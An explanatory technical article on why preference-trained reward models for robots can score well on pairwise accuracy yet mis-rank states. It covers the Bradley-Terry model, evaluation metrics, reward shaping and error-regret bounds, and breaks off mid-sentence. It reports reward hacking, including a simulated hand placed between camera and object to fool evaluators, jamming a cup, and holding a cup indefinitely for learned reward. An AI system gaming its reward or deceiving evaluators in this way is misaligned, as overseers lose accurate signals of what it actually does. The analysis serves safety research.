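# Why learned reward models accurate on pairwise comparisons can still mis-rank particular states in robot learning

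## How a robot's reward is learned from comparisons, and what accuracy measures

Engineers can train a robot with a reward model, a neural network that has learned from comparisons which of two pieces of robot behaviour is better. Such a network can order most held-out pairs correctly, 96.6% of them in one case, and still score a spinning arm above a reaching one, or the wrong drawer above the right one.

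When a robot arm moves a cup from a table onto a shelf, the *state* at any moment is the condition of the arm and its surroundings, including the joint angles, the cup's position, and whether the fingers are holding it. The robot's software receives the state as a list of measured numbers or as camera images. A *policy* is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns the current state into an action, such as a small movement of each joint. One attempt at the task produces a *trajectory*, or run, which is the whole sequence of states and actions. A *reward* is a number attached to each step of the run, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that its runs earn a higher return. The *true reward* is the score that expresses what the designer wants. Someone can write it down in a simulator, but usually not for a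 real robot.

A simple reward for the cup would be 1 when it stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. This is accurate but sparse, so on a long task the robot may fumble for hours before it receives any reward. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) still call reward design a central bottleneck. In their example of setting a table, a good reward would have to cover where the cutlery lies, how gently the robot treats the plates, whether it points a knife at anyone, and how long the task takes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the same point with the example of scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote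 it.

People can usually recognise a well-scrambled egg, though. They could in principle score every attempt, but reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch. So Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the robot's interactions and trained a network to predict the rest of the judgments.

### From a comparison to a number

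The network has to produce numbers, while the person only says "this one". The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write R(A) for the predicted return of run A, that is, the sum of the rewards the network gives to its steps. The model then takes the probability that a person prefers A to B to be the logistic function of the difference:

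P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

When the two returns are equal, the model gives A a 50% probability of being chosen, and this probability approaches 100% as A's return grows relative to the other's. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one labelled pair is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

Suppose that in run A the arm lifts the cup, carries it and sets it on the shelf, and the network gives the four successive steps rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. In run B the arm lifts the cup and drops it, and the rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.0. The returns are 2.5 and 1.0, a difference of 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.82. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.20 and the update pushes the two returns further apart, with a strength of 0.18. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.70 and the update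 pushes the returns towards each other, with a strength of 0.82. Repeated updates of this second kind would eventually reverse their order. In both cases, the strength of the push equals the probability the network gave to the choice the person rejected. Had A led by 5, a choice of A would have pushed with a strength of only 0.007, so pairs that the network already separates widely in the right order contribute almost nothing to further training.

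The formula uses only the difference between the two reward sums, so adding the same constant to every step of two equally long runs changes no prediction. This is why Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to an average of zero before using them.

The formula also makes assumptions about how people choose, some of them doubtful. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better run is obvious. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated labellers, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) multiply the returns by a "rationality constant". At zero the labeller chooses at random, and as the constant grows the labeller approaches perfect accuracy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) raise a deeper objection in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They argue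 that people judge behaviour by how far it departs from the best decisions available, regardless of the reward it collects. For example, two clips of two steps each, with a reward of −1 per step, tie under the summed-reward formula even if one follows the best route and the other ends up four steps' worth of reward behind it, but most people would not call them a tie. According to their analysis, a network fitted to such judgments with the standard formula learns something other than a reward, although using it as a reward does little harm if the designer avoids a particular pitfall.

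Methods also differ in what the labeller compares. RL-VLM-F uses single images, and has a vision-language model (a network that takes both pictures and text) judge which of two is closer to the goal. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. They found that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons for the same result, and that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Torne and colleagues favour comparing whole runs, because short clips may come from different stages of a task. There is no sensible way to say, for example, whether a good grasp is better than a mediocre placement. Comparing whole runs avoids this problem, but the label is coarser because one verdict has to cover everything that happened.

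### Two kinds of reward model

The experiments on this problem use two rather different sorts of network under the same name.

The older kind of reward model is small and takes measured features of the state as input. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used one with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Its inputs include joint angles, joint velocities and the distance from the tip of the arm to its target, and its output is the reward for a single step. It learns one task, and its only training data are labelled pairs of whole runs. It is useful for research because one can inspect which inputs drive the score.

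Newer reward models score video. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built *Robometer* by further training a four-billion-parameter vision-language model on more than a million runs from 21 kinds of robot. Given a written instruction and a video, Robometer estimates, for each frame, task progress between 0 and 1 and the probability that the task is done. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. RoboReward, a competing model, gives a score from 1 to 5.

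The small network learns its reward entirely from comparisons, but Robometer does so only partly. Its progress estimates come from labels that are easier to obtain because they are based on elapsed time. In an expert demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. Comparisons supplement these labels, and people did not have to make them one by one. Liang and colleagues generated them by comparing an expert run with a failed one, by pairing a video with an instruction that belongs to another video, and by playing part of a successful run backwards so that the robot appears to undo its progress.

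Either kind of reward model then stands in for the true reward. The policy attempts the task, the reward model scores the attempt, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Some designs use the score itself as the reward, while others reward changes in the score. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds the term γp(next) − p(now) to the task's own reward, where p is predicted progress and γ is a discount factor just below 1. If predicted progress rises from 0.60 to 0.65 while the cup is falling, this term adds about 0.05 to the robot's reward even though the robot has dropped the cup.

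Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define the aim of this process as finding the policy that maximises expected reward over the runs that the same policy produces. This causes much of the difficulty. The test data in ordinary supervised learning are fixed, but here each improvement of the policy changes the states that the reward model has to score next, and nothing keeps them close to the ones it learned from. Christiano and colleagues saw the effect in 2017 when they collected all their labels at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. To address this, they kept asking people for new labels as the policy changed. Many robot experiments since then have left the reward model frozen, because a general-purpose model is much less useful if it needs new labels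 for each task.

### What the accuracy figures count

Four measures recur, and they answer different questions.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of labelled pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Random guessing gets 50%. Because accuracy is an average over pairs, it depends on which pairs are in the test. The 96.6% quoted at the start is from Tien and colleagues' simulated reaching arm, on 1,770 test pairs. Those are all the pairs that 60 runs can form (60 × 59 / 2), so the figure rests on only 60 runs. The runs came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, so many pairs presumably compare a competent run with a much worse one. Accuracy also ignores margins, so a pair that the model orders correctly by a tiny difference in reward counts as much as one it orders correctly by a large difference. Tian and colleagues compare only runs of the same task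 and leave out pairs that the human evaluator scored equally. They then pool the remaining pairs, which gives more weight to tasks with more pairs.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. It is pairwise accuracy on success-failure pairs, and it never compares one failure with another. Because it averages over all failures, it can be split by kind of failure. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, do this for a robot told to open a particular drawer. Let λ be the share of failures in which the robot acts on the wrong object. Then

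AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against all other failures)

Before any training on the learned reward, their robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, which makes λ about 0.17. Robometer's overall AUROC on these runs was 0.850. Against the wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, hardly better than chance, so against the other failures it must have been about 0.91. A model that scored every wrong-drawer run above every success, but matched Robometer on the other failures, would still have an overall AUROC of 0.76, which many people would consider usable.

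*Kendall's tau* is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random ordering gives 0 on average. Liang and colleagues compute it from the final scores of failed, mediocre and successful runs of the same task, so unlike AUROC it also measures how well a model orders the imperfect runs. Robometer, the best model in the comparison, reaches 0.64 on robots and scenes outside its training data. If there are no ties, it orders (1 + 0.64) / 2 = 82% of pairs correctly and 18% wrongly.

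When some pairs are tied, tau alone doesn't give the share of pairs in the right order. A model that can only answer 1 to 5 will give many runs the same score, and the version of tau that Liang and colleagues use includes tied pairs in the total number of pairs but counts them as neither right nor wrong. RoboReward's larger version has a tau of 0.47, which would mean 73.5% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. If a fifth of the pairs were tied, 63.5% would be right, 16.5% wrong and the rest tied.

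*Value-order correlation* is computed within a single run. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, introduced it as the rank correlation between the progress a model predicts for each frame of an expert video and the order in which the frames occurred. (Liang and colleagues use Pearson correlation instead.) It is averaged over frames and then over successful runs. Leaving out failed runs is a serious gap, because a model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score. In practice, Ma and colleagues found that a vision-language model, shown the frames in order and simply asked for progress, tends to return steadily rising numbers for any video, good or bad. They had to shuffle the frames to get informative predictions.

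Liang and colleagues' tests show how little this last measure constrains the others. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels had a value-order correlation of 0.93 but a tau of 0.31, which means it ordered about 65% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. Adding comparisons and failed runs to the training doubled the tau but barely changed the correlation, which was 0.94.

Three of the four measures also treat the labels as correct, so they can't detect mistakes in them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work with Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through one camera. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI addressed this by drawing thick white lines into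 the scene to help people judge depth. A reward model could have had perfect pairwise accuracy there by agreeing with every judgment people made from the bad angle. The spinning arm failure is stranger because Tien and colleagues computed their labels from the true reward, so nobody misjudged anything, yet the learned reward still went wrong.

### Two ways to get the order wrong

"Mis-ranking" covers two different errors, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

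In the first kind of error, the model puts *single states* in the wrong order. Nie and colleagues give the example of a cup that slips from the gripper on its way to the shelf and lands back on the table. It is hard to say how much progress the robot has made at that point, but it is clearly less than just before the drop. A model that scores the state after the drop higher has made this error, even if it ranks the run as a whole correctly.

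In the second, the model puts *kinds of outcome* in the wrong order. In one run from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to place an onion in a pot places an egg on the pot and leaves the onion on the table. The correct score is 1 out of 5, but the two versions of RoboReward give it 4 and 5. Newer general-purpose models make similar mistakes. In a test run from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot drops a product into the wrong basket, yet the progress estimates from both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna keep rising, and Opus's reaches the maximum.

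The same work shows that a model can score a wrong outcome correctly in one run and miss repeated setbacks in another. On the wrong-basket run, a specialised model named VLAC-Cut was the only one whose estimate ended near zero, as it should. On another run, a robot failed three times before getting two flowers to stay in a vase, and VLAC-Cut's estimate kept rising through every failure. These are single runs chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common either error is.

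There are three common explanations for why a reward model that tests well can still mis-rank important states. *Reward misidentification* means that the network has learned a reward that passes held-out tests but yields bad behaviour when a policy optimises it, typically because it relies on features that were only correlated with good behaviour in the data. *Distribution shift* means that the trained policy visits states unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores may be arbitrary. *Reward hacking* means that the policy raises its learned reward through behaviour that the true reward does not favour. These problems can occur together. Tien and colleagues describe how optimising a misidentified reward causes distribution shift by driving the policy away from familiar states.

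## Why labels on whole trajectories leave the reward of single states open

A person who compares two whole runs gives one verdict on everything that happened in them. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that verdict bears only on the difference between two sums. If the reward depends on the state alone, the difference is

R(A) − R(B) = Σ (n_A(s) − n_B(s)) × r(s)

where r(s) is the learned reward of state s, n_A(s) is the number of steps that run A spends in it, and the sum runs over all states. A state that occurs equally often in both runs has a coefficient of zero. Its reward could be 1, −1 or a million without changing the predicted probability or the loss. In a neural network the reward of that state will still move during training, because the same weights produce all the scores, but it moves only as a side effect of fitting other states.

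In a simplified version of the earlier cup example, the robot's task has four states: the hand approaches the cup, the hand grasps it, the cup lies where it dropped, and the cup stands on the shelf.

| | approach | grasp | drop | placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Learned reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the only labelled pair compares approach-grasp-placed with approach-grasp-drop. The true returns are 3 and 0, and the learned returns are 2 and −1. The true and learned rewards both rank the successful run first, so pairwise accuracy is perfect. The gap is 3 under each, so both predict that a person will choose the successful run 95% of the time. More labels on this pair would not distinguish the two rewards, because approach and grasp occur in both runs and cancel, so the label constrains only the difference in reward between placed and drop.

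The learned reward nevertheless ranks drop above grasp. In the unlabelled run approach-drop-drop, the hand knocks the cup over and leaves it there. This run has a true return of −2 and a learned return of 0, while approach-grasp-drop has a true return of 0 and a learned return of −1. So the learned reward ranks knocking the cup over above picking it up and dropping it.

How much this matters depends on how reliably the robot can place the cup. A robot that places it reliably still earns the most learned reward by doing so. But if a grasp leads to a placed cup with probability p and to a drop otherwise, the expected learned return from grasping is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is negative when p is below one third. In that case the robot earns more learned reward by knocking the cup over than by trying to place it, even though trying is better under the true reward at every p.

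One more label, comparing approach-grasp-drop with approach-drop-drop, would fix this because the approach and one drop cancel, leaving grasp against drop. But someone has to have recorded such a run. Held-out pairs usually come from the same collection of runs as the training pairs, so if that collection contains no knocked-over cups, the test doesn't either. A state that appears only rarely hardly affects the average error.

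### Reversed states that do no harm

It is tempting to conclude that one should simply look for states in the wrong order. That is too quick, because two rewards can disagree about many states and still make the same policy best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward that have no effect on various things one might compute from it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is an obvious example for the best policy. A less obvious one is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the run, and replace the reward R by

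R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the robot takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof that this is harmless. Along a run, each Φ enters the sum once with a plus sign, when the robot arrives in the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything cancels except the two ends, so a run of T steps has the new return

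G′ = G + γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The policy does not affect the first state. The term for the last state is zero if that state ends the run, and in an endless run it approaches zero if Φ is bounded. The return of every policy from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ as a credit for each state, which is subtracted from the total of every run that starts there.

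In the cup example, if γ is 1 and Φ is 3 for grasp and 0 for everything else, the reward for moving from approach to grasp rises from 1 to 4, and the reward for moving from grasp to placed falls from 2 to −1. Judged step by step, a grasp now looks far better than a placed cup, which is the reverse of the true order. Yet the three runs still have returns of 3, 0 and −2, as they do under the true reward. Grasping the cup repeatedly doesn't raise the return, since the robot loses the 3 whenever it lets go. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that single steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

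The work of Jenner and colleagues also gives a way to tell the two cases apart. Shaping adds the same total to any two runs that share their first state, last state and length. Approach-grasp-drop and approach-drop-drop share all three, but the learned reward in the table lowers the return of one by 1 and raises the return of the other by 2, so it can't be a shaped version of the true reward. Allowing for rescaling as well doesn't change this, because neither a positive factor nor an equal addition can reverse the order of two runs. Anyone with a simulator could rule out shaping by finding two equally long runs with the same first and last states that the two rewards rank oppositely.

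A disagreement that fails the check may still be harmless in a particular task. Skalse and colleagues describe a wider class of reward changes that leave the same actions best in every state, but which changes qualify depends on the dynamics, meaning how the robot and its surroundings behave. Potential-based shaping is the only addition to a reward that keeps the same actions best under any dynamics.

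Two details limit how often errors in a robot's reward model can be treated as harmless shaping. First, in the shaped cup reward, dropping the cup lowers the reward by 4 after a grasp but by 1 straight after the approach, and a network that scores one state or image at a time can't represent that difference. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting rewards to the current state leaves fewer shaping transformations available, though usually not none. Second, shaping places a condition on final states. The progress bonus of Nie and colleagues, γp(next) − p(now), has the shaping form, so a bad progress estimate halfway through a run should not change which policy is best, provided the designer sets progress to zero when the run ends. Otherwise, a run that stops with the cup on the floor and an estimated progress of 0.9 keeps that 0.9, discounted, as extra reward.

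### What unlimited labels would settle

Skalse and colleagues also worked out what infinite data would leave undetermined. Suppose labellers choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts and compare every possible pair of runs from the starting states infinitely often. Then the labels determine everything about the reward except shaping (with the same Φ at every starting state) and the rewards of steps the robot can never reach, neither of which matters as long as the task stays the same.

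This result counts against the strongest version of the cancellation argument, because labels on whole runs can in principle reveal the reward of single states. They fail to do so in the cup example because some runs are missing, and real datasets lack nearly all possible runs.

The theorem also depends heavily on the labellers' mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of the gap between two runs can be inferred from the share of people who choose the worse one. If everyone always picks the run with the higher return, the labels give only an order, which may not be enough to determine the reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a small decision problem. A safe action earns 0, and a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize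 is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is the better choice only in the first case. A labeller who compares outcomes by their reward, without error, ranks them prize, safe, loss in both cases. Even infinitely many such labels are therefore consistent with both rewards, and so with both policies.

If labellers make errors as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the two cases produce slightly different labels. The model predicts that a labeller will choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. No robotics laboratory collects enough labels on one pair to detect that difference, and ordinary human mistakes would hide it anyway.

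Even without noise, comparisons between equally long runs cannot detect a constant added to every step's reward, because it cancels out. That constant can still change the best policy if the robot can end the task early. Knox and colleagues use a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 higher everywhere, each step has a reward of +1 and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Similarly, a robot whose run stops when the cup is on the shelf would collect more reward by delaying. The constant causes this failure without changing the order of the states. The usual protection is to give all runs a fixed length.

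### Labels that reflect regret

So far the labeller has compared sums of reward. Knox and colleagues turn their objection to this assumption into a formula based on *regret*, the return that a segment gives up relative to the best decisions. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

regret(A) = V(first state) − (R(A) + V(last state))

where V is the best return obtainable from a state onwards. The probability of choosing A over B is then the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A). In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape costs reward and the first car has lost nothing so far, so the summed-reward model favours the car that is about to crash. The regret model favours the one that got away.

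Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels always determine the set of best policies, with or without noise. In the problem with the prize, a labeller who goes by regret ranks both outcomes of the risky action above the safe one if the prize is 11, and below it if the prize is 9. When the prize is 11, the labeller must therefore prefer a run that lost 10 to a run that lost nothing, because the gamble was sound. That seems a lot to ask of someone watching a robot smash a glass, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it.

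Their evidence from people favours the regret model, though not overwhelmingly. Fifty people gave 1,812 preferences about a delivery van on a grid, after learning what each road surface and obstacle cost. On held-out preferences, random guessing had a loss of 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. With fewer than about 100 labels, the regret model led to near-best policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-best policies, but the researchers had gathered some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, the summed-reward model led to a policy that did worse than moving at random.

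In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues show that if people judge by regret but the training assumes summed reward, the network learns the *optimal advantage* of each action. This is the highest return possible after taking the action minus the highest return possible from the state, so it is zero for every best action and negative for all others. Using the exact advantage as a reward is harmless, because the highest return from any state is then zero and only a policy that always takes a best action achieves it. The advantage is the true reward after shaping with Φ = V. It also speeds up learning, because each step's reward shows at once whether the action was right. These properties may explain why the standard method works as well as it does.

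The pitfall comes from approximation errors, because of which the best action in a state may score 0.1 or −0.1 in a learned advantage function instead of 0. Suppose lifting the cup scores 0.10 and lowering it scores −0.05. Each cycle then earns 0.05, so without discounting the best policy under this reward is to lift and lower the cup forever. If every loop has a negative sum, the policy instead ends the task as soon as it can, even where it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grids, comparing a policy optimised for the learned advantage with one that takes the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which did better.

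They recommend including labelled segments that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step. This moves the best score in each state towards zero, but not all the way. They warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing the task often remains.

### Shorter segments and single states

Asking people whether a grasp is better than a drop would work in the cup example, and some robot experiments add comparisons between moments of the same run for this reason. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of segments of every length, with Bradley-Terry noise and unlimited data, determine the reward of every possible step exactly, leaving no ambiguity even from reward shaping. However, their proof compares a single step with no step at all, and it is hard to imagine how to show a person that pair.

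Short segments of one fixed length are much less informative. Knox and colleagues give a construction that works for any length, and a simple example illustrates the idea for single steps. Suppose a robot can end a task in one step with a reward of −10 or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The two-step route is better because its total is −8. If its steps have a reward of −6 each, the total is −12 and the direct route is better. A labeller who compares single steps without error prefers the step with the higher reward in both cases and so gives the same labels. Comparisons of single steps also carry no information about the discount factor, which can change the best policy.

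Single frames also need more comparisons, and short clips can be hard to compare. Torne and colleagues have annotators compare whole runs separately on qualities the annotators name themselves, such as speed and carefulness. Across six manipulation tasks, their method beat training on success labels or on single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. Each pair of runs yields more information, but if scores depend only on the state, the score of a state that occurs equally often in both runs still cancels out of each comparison.

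The more serious difficulty is that people judge a segment partly by what they expect to happen after it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that a chess player who compares two stretches of a game will look at the final positions and judge who is likely to win. People will choose the stretch in which a queen is captured, even though capturing it isn't the goal. The shorter the segment, the more their choice depends on what they expect to come next. Most people would rate a single image of a cup held above a shelf highly, even though nothing has been achieved yet.

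*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes what happens when people choose according to the reward so far plus the best return they expect afterwards, but the learning method assumes they choose by reward alone. If the labels compare single steps from the same state and connect all states, then with unlimited data the learned reward for a state equals a constant plus V, the best return people expect from that state. With longer segments, the network learns a mixture of V and the reward.

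Even a mixture can lead the robot to the worst possible behavior. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states, which can be described using the cup. Placing a cup gives a reward of 20, holding it above the shelf gives −1 per step, and after each placement the robot waits about 100 steps for the next cup. Placing every cup therefore earns about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for holding the cup is +1 instead of −1, because holding it looks like the work of a robot that is nearly done. Under this learned reward, the robot earns 1 per step by holding the cup forever and only about 0.2 by placing cups, so it holds the cup and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture is enough to cause this in this kind of task, provided that the final reward is large and the wait is long.

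A learned advantage has been found to make a decent reward even though people look ahead when they compare trajectories, mostly because the network can express the difference between two states. An advantage function scores a step, so it can subtract the expected future success of the state the robot left from that of the state it reached, and it gives no reward for standing still. A network that scores states alone can't do this subtraction, so it rewards the same expected success again at every step the robot stays. This is a good reason to reward changes in a progress score instead of the score itself, as some newer robot methods do.

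Marklund and Van Roy prefer to change the formula and learn the reward and the expected future return as separate functions. Under their assumptions, this recovers the right reward even if the labeller is wrong about what will happen next. By contrast, if a labeller mistakenly believes that a dead end leads to treasure and prefers the run that enters it, a method based on regret infers that the dead end itself is valuable.

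Another approach is to train the labellers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to judge by either summed reward or regret. In the grid task used for training, both groups followed their formula more closely than an untrained group. In a new task with different rewards, only the training in summed reward still had an effect, perhaps because the regret training had tired people out. A robotics team would need the regret training to transfer, because it can only teach people to calculate regret on a task whose true reward it already knows.

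## Why a low average error can allow a large loss after training

Even if the labels produce a learned reward that is nearly right on average over the recorded data, a robot trained on it can still obtain none of the true reward available.

Suppose a robot has 100 steps to put a cup on a shelf. The true reward is 1 for each step the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The reward model is correct except when the gripper jams the cup against the shelf's edge, when it gives 1 instead of 0, perhaps because a jammed cup looks much like a placed one on camera. Jammed states make up 1% of the recorded steps, so the model's mean error is 0.01.

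Placing the cup takes 20 steps, which leaves 80 steps of reward, so the true and learned returns are both 80. Jamming it takes 10 steps and has a true return of 0 but a learned return of 90, so training on the learned reward favours jamming. The learned return exceeds the true return by 1 in an average recorded run and by 90 in a run of the trained policy. The reward model hasn't changed, but its mean error per step has risen from 0.01 to 0.90 because the robot now spends most of its time in states where the model is wrong.

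Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness. With 60 runs, each run appears in 59 of the 1,770 possible pairs. A model could rank the worst run first, order the other 59 perfectly and still have an accuracy of 96.7%, about what Tien and colleagues measured for their reaching arm. (Their model's errors need not have looked like this.)

### A guarantee and its limits

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*: the reward model has a low error on its training distribution, but the policy that is best under it has a large regret. Both terms have exact definitions. Let D(s, a) be the share of the data in which the robot takes action a in state s, R the true reward and R̂ the learned one. Then

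expected error = Σ D(s, a) × |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / (max R − min R)

The regret of a policy π is the true return it gives up, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies:

regret(π) = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_worst)

where J is the expected discounted return under the true reward. It runs from 0 to 1, and the jamming robot has a regret of 1, since nothing earns less than 0 in that task.

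Fluri and colleagues then fix a permitted error ε and a regret limit L. They call D *safe* if every reward model with an expected error of at most ε leads only to policies with a regret below L. D is therefore unsafe if even one reward model within the error limit can lead to a policy with a regret of L or more, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

If D gives every state-action pair some positive probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. The average error weights each pair's error by how often the pair occurs, so if the rarest pair has frequency d, the error on any pair is at most ε/d, measured in units of the reward's range. The learned reward therefore misjudges any policy by at most ε/d per step. The trained policy scores at least as high as the best policy under the learned reward, so its true reward can fall short of the best policy's by at most the overestimate of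 its own reward plus the underestimate of the best policy's. That total is at most 2ε/d per step, which goes to zero as ε does.

Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives a slightly better condition. D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (J_best − J_worst)/(max R − min R) × d × L

The factors before d multiply to at most 0.71, because the range of discounted returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of the reward. So the required error is at most 0.71 × d × L, and d can be very small. A toy version of the cup task with 10 × 10 × 10 gripper positions, 10 cup positions and 6 possible moves has 60,000 state-action pairs, so the rarest one makes up at most 1/60,000 of the data. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the expected error has to be below about 1.2 millionths of the reward's range. An error of 0.01 is more than 8,000 times that limit. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight up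 to a factor of √2, so a better proof couldn't relax this requirement much. With camera images, the data leave out nearly all possible inputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

For an ε fixed in advance, the data distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and all the state-action pairs it visits together make up less than ε of the data. To build a harmful reward model, one can copy the true reward and raise the reward of every pair this policy visits to the maximum. Each of those rewards changes by at most the full range of the reward, and the pairs make up less than ε of the data, so the expected error, as a fraction of that range, stays below ε. But the policy now collects the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward.

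In some tasks no dataset is safe. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share a state-action pair, their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a share of ε or less. Fluri's example is a chatbot that can give a harmful answer in so many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, that any training set will miss some of them.

This condition is harder to meet for robots. Every run begins in one of a few starting states, so two policies can avoid sharing a state-action pair only if they take different first actions. A gripper with six moves has at most six such policies, far short of the 100 needed for an ε of 0.01, although an arm with continuous joint commands has more than enough. The jammed cup doesn't meet the earlier condition either, because the robot reaches the shelf through states that are common in the data. The loss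 happens anyway, so these conditions are sufficient for a large loss but not necessary. Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test, a set of linear inequalities that D satisfies if and only if it is safe. Writing down the inequalities requires the dynamics and the true reward, which is unknown when a reward model is needed.

### Penalties and preference labels

A common precaution is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the initial one. Fluri and colleagues prove both results again for this case. If the data cover every pair and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy.

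For a fixed error, though, a large loss is still possible with the penalty. The data are unsafe if some deterministic policy has the worst possible true return and the pairs it visits make up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C is finite and depends on the task, the penalty and L. The construction is the same as before, except that the learned reward must now be high enough to offset the penalty too, so a larger error has to fit into a smaller share of the data.

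The theorem on preferences covers the standard setup for chatbots. The policy receives one situation and gives one response, people compare pairs of responses from the reference policy, and the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's response probabilities are from the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy gives every response some probability, but in each situation at least one bad response is rare enough. Then a reward model can predict people's choices to within ε, and the policy trained on it can still have a regret of L or more. A rare response hardly ever appears in a comparison, so a wrong score for it adds almost nothing to the reward model's average error.

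This theorem doesn't directly fit a robot, which makes many decisions in a row. Fluri and colleagues also show that a low expected error implies a low value of many common training losses, so the harmful reward models they construct would have low values of those losses too. The guarantee doesn't carry over to training on comparisons, because a low comparison loss doesn't imply a low expected error. In the earlier example with the grasp and the drop, the reward model predicted its labelled pair perfectly but had an error of 2 on the grasp.

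Expected error can also overstate how much a reward model's errors matter, because it counts a constant added to every score even when the constant is harmless, as it is in runs of fixed length. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Pointwise or Pairwise* by subtracting the average score across the actions available in each situation, and they derive regret bounds from the remaining error.

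What the penalty measures matters a great deal for robots. The usual KL penalty compares actions, and small changes in action add up. A gripper that drifts one millimetre further left at each step is 10 centimetres away after 100 steps. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a penalty on actions alone generally can't guarantee any lower limit on the true reward, whereas one based on how often the policy visits each state-action pair can. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the steps of the initial policy, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward on those steps. For a policy that visits only pairs the initial policy sometimes visits,

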